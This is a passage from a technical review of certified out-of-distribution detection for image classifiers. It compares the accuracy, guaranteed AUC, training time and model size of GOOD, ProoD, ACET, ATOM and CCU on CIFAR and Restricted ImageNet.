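Accuracy stays between 88.5% and 90.4% and shows no trend. Dogs appear both among the classes and among the outliers. This conflict affects detection but hardly affects accuracy, because a network that lowers its confidence on a dog from 90% to 40% still gives the right label as long as "dog" remains the top class.

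Strengthening the guarantee lowers clean AUC only a little at first, but much more later. Going from GOOD₀ to GOOD₆₀ raises guaranteed AUC by 34.9 points and lowers clean AUC by 4.3, while going from GOOD₈₀ to GOOD₁₀₀ raises guaranteed AUC by 11.9 points and lowers clean AUC by 15.6. GOOD₈₀, the version Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer, detects unperturbed CIFAR-100 photographs only slightly better than a plain network and 6.8 points worse than OE. GOOD₁₀₀ is 14.3 points worse than the plain network, which was not trained on outliers.

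Neither ACET nor ATOM offers a certificate. ACET has a clean AUC close to OE's and a much higher AUC under attack than any version of GOOD. This would mean that GOOD gives up a lot of detection performance for its certificates, but ACET's robustness may not be real. A later ACET model that Meinke and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 had an AUC of only 4.0% under attack on the same photographs, and its accuracy was 1.6 points below the plain network's. On CIFAR-100, the one retrained ATOM model that stayed robust had an accuracy of 68.3%, nine points below the plain network's.

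### ProoD's cost appears in the guarantee

ProoD's accuracy matches OE's, as expected, because ProoD takes its label from an unrestricted classifier. With the main training outliers, ProoD and OE reached 94.99% and 94.91% on CIFAR-10, 77.16% and 77.25% on CIFAR-100, and 97.25% and 97.10% on Restricted ImageNet. In an appendix, Meinke and colleagues give 76.51% for what they describe as the same ProoD model on CIFAR-100, which would put it 0.7 points below OE instead of 0.1. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as the outliers, ProoD averaged 95.60% and OE 95.56%.

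ProoD's clean detection is also close to OE's, with some exceptions. For CIFAR-10, ProoD's AUC was 1.3 points lower than OE's on CIFAR-100 photographs and 1.0 point higher on SVHN. The largest loss was on CIFAR-10 photographs when Meinke and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with Tiny Images, where ProoD's AUC was 80.5%, compared with 83.9% for OE.

The close match comes partly from the rule for choosing the bias shift Δ, which put exceeding OE's clean AUC before the strength of the guarantee. The guarantee is weaker as a result, and comparing ProoD with its own detector shows by how much. Each AUC below is a percentage averaged over the four sets of test outliers in that setting.

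| In-distribution, training outliers | Δ | Clean AUC: OE | Clean AUC: ProoD | Guaranteed AUC: detector alone | Guaranteed AUC: ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OpenImages | 3 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet, other ImageNet photographs | 4 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 81.8 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100, OpenImages | 5 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 50.9 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | 3 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
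| CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | 1 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 61.9 | 29.1 |

In the first three rows, the loss of guaranteed AUC grows with the shift, as expected, from 12 points at Δ = 3 to 21 at Δ = 4 and 34 at Δ = 5. But the last row loses 33 points with a shift of only 1, so the shift doesn't fully explain the loss. A CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels almost a quarter of its test images and is probably unsure about many others. Like the dog at 60% in the earlier example, these photographs can rank below an outlier's certificate even if the detector recognises both correctly.

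"Almost for free" is therefore a fair description of the effect on accuracy, and nearly so for clean detection. But the combined model's guaranteed AUC is between a fifth and two thirds lower than that of the detector alone.

### Why certifying outliers costs less accuracy

Certifying the labels of in-distribution images greatly reduces accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared GOOD's accuracy on unperturbed images with that of the interval-bound classifiers of Gowal and colleagues. On SVHN, those classifiers reached 85.2% accuracy at a radius of 0.01, while GOOD₁₀₀ reached 96.3% at 0.03. On CIFAR-10, they reached 71.2% at 2/255, while GOOD₈₀ reached 90.1% at the slightly larger radius of 0.01. The interval-bound classifiers' labels could be proved for an even smaller share of images.

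An example shows why the two problems differ so much. Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for every cat and dog and 0 for every outlier. The second is 0.505 for cats, 0.495 for dogs and 0.5 for outliers. At a radius of 0.01, an attacker can turn 0.505 into 0.495, so the ball around a cat overlaps the ball around a dog, and no classifier can give the right label throughout both. A classifier trained for in-distribution certificates would have to ignore the second number, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

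An outlier certificate does not require this. Take the network

h₁ = ReLU(1000(x₂ − 0.5) − 20(1 − x₁))

h₂ = ReLU(−1000(x₂ − 0.5) − 20(1 − x₁))

with h₁ as the logit for "cat" and h₂ as the logit for "dog". On a cat, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the confidence is 99.3%, and dogs get the same confidence in the opposite class. Accuracy is 100%. In the ball around an outlier, x₁ is at most 0.01 and x₂ is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the input to each ReLU is at most 10 − 19.8 = −9.8. Both units are off throughout the ball, and the certificate is 50%, the lowest possible value.

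The network still separates cats from dogs by a fragile difference, and an attacker can still change a cat's label. The certificate requires only that this difference has no effect on inputs that are clearly not animals, which the robust first number ensures. If some outliers also had a first number of 1, the certificate would again conflict with separating the classes, as it does for GOOD on CIFAR-10. ProoD puts the robust test in a separate network, so the test doesn't affect the label.

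In-distribution certificates have improved since 2020, with SABR reaching 57.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. But in 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* still described the accuracy of the best certified networks on unperturbed images as "far from ideal". The paper proposes distillation, in which the certified network learns to imitate the internal features of a teacher network. The teacher is trained only on attacks, which makes it more accurate but hard to certify.

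*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. The certified network is trained to match the teacher's output on the unperturbed image even when its own input is under attack, and a separate interval-bound term keeps it certifiable. In a shared setup, this raised the share of proved labels by up to 5.4 percentage points over imitating features. Training takes as much computation as an attack and interval bounds combined, plus one pass through the teacher.

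### Training time and stability

CCU trains for 100 epochs, the same number as its baselines. Its extra computation is fitting the two Gaussian mixtures before training and evaluating them during training.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, GOOD trains for 900 epochs, starting from a trained CEDA network. The CEDA baselines took 420 epochs, so the total may be about 1,300. Each GOOD training step also requires computing interval bounds for the outliers. ACET needed only 100 epochs in the same experiments, but its attack takes 40 gradient steps per batch of outliers, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network. Meinke and colleagues considered this kind of adversarial training computationally infeasible at ImageNet resolution and did not attempt it for ACET or ATOM.

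GOOD's long training schedule mainly guards against the collapse described earlier. Meinke and colleagues write that 100 epochs would have been enough for ProoD's more stable detector on CIFAR, although they used 1,000 for slightly better results.

They report the following times for ProoD:

| Dataset | Detector | Classifier, for each shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 1,000 epochs, about 16 hours on one GPU | 100 epochs, about 4 hours 20 minutes on one GPU |
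| Restricted ImageNet | 50 epochs, about 44 hours on one GPU | 75 epochs, about 15 hours on four faster GPUs |

Choosing the shift means training a classifier for each of seven candidate values, which multiplies the times in the second column by seven. On CIFAR, the classifiers take about 30 hours and the whole procedure 46, roughly eleven times as long as training one classifier. On Restricted ImageNet, the seven classifiers would take about 105 hours on the four GPUs. A developer who knew how common outliers were in the application could fix the shift in advance and train only one classifier. With the shorter detector schedule, the total on CIFAR might then be about six hours.

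The Restricted ImageNet runs used several GPUs, each of which normalized its own share of the batch. Meinke and colleagues therefore had to interleave in-distribution images and outliers, because placing one group after the other would have left some GPUs with only outliers.

### Model size and image resolution

ProoD's CIFAR detector takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for the GOOD network, but GOOD's network also classifies, while ProoD needs a separate classifier. Meinke and colleagues report that GOOD still takes more than twice as much memory as ProoD's detector and classifier together. GOOD's network is also larger than a ResNet-50, which is much deeper and more accurate.

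About 95% of GOOD's weights are in a single layer, which connects the 65,536 outputs of the last convolutional layer to 512 units and has about 33.6 million weights. ProoD's detector first averages neighbouring values, which leaves 16,384 outputs, and connects these to 128 units with 2.1 million weights. Larger detectors did not give better guarantees on CIFAR-10, so the small size seems to have no drawback.

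ProoD has also reached the highest resolution of the methods compared here. The layer sizes of its detector for Restricted ImageNet imply a detector of about 28 MB and images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each image has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. GOOD's published results stop at 32 × 32 pixels. Restricted ImageNet has only nine broad animal classes, however, so ProoD's result doesn't show whether it scales to ImageNet's thousand classes.

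CCU would be hard to use on 224 × 224 images without changing its distance, which multiplies each image by a square matrix with one row and one column per input value. For CIFAR, the matrix has 9.4 million entries, almost as many as a ResNet-18 has weights. For 224 × 224 images, which have 150,528 input values, it would have 22.7 billion entries and take up about 90 GB at four bytes each.
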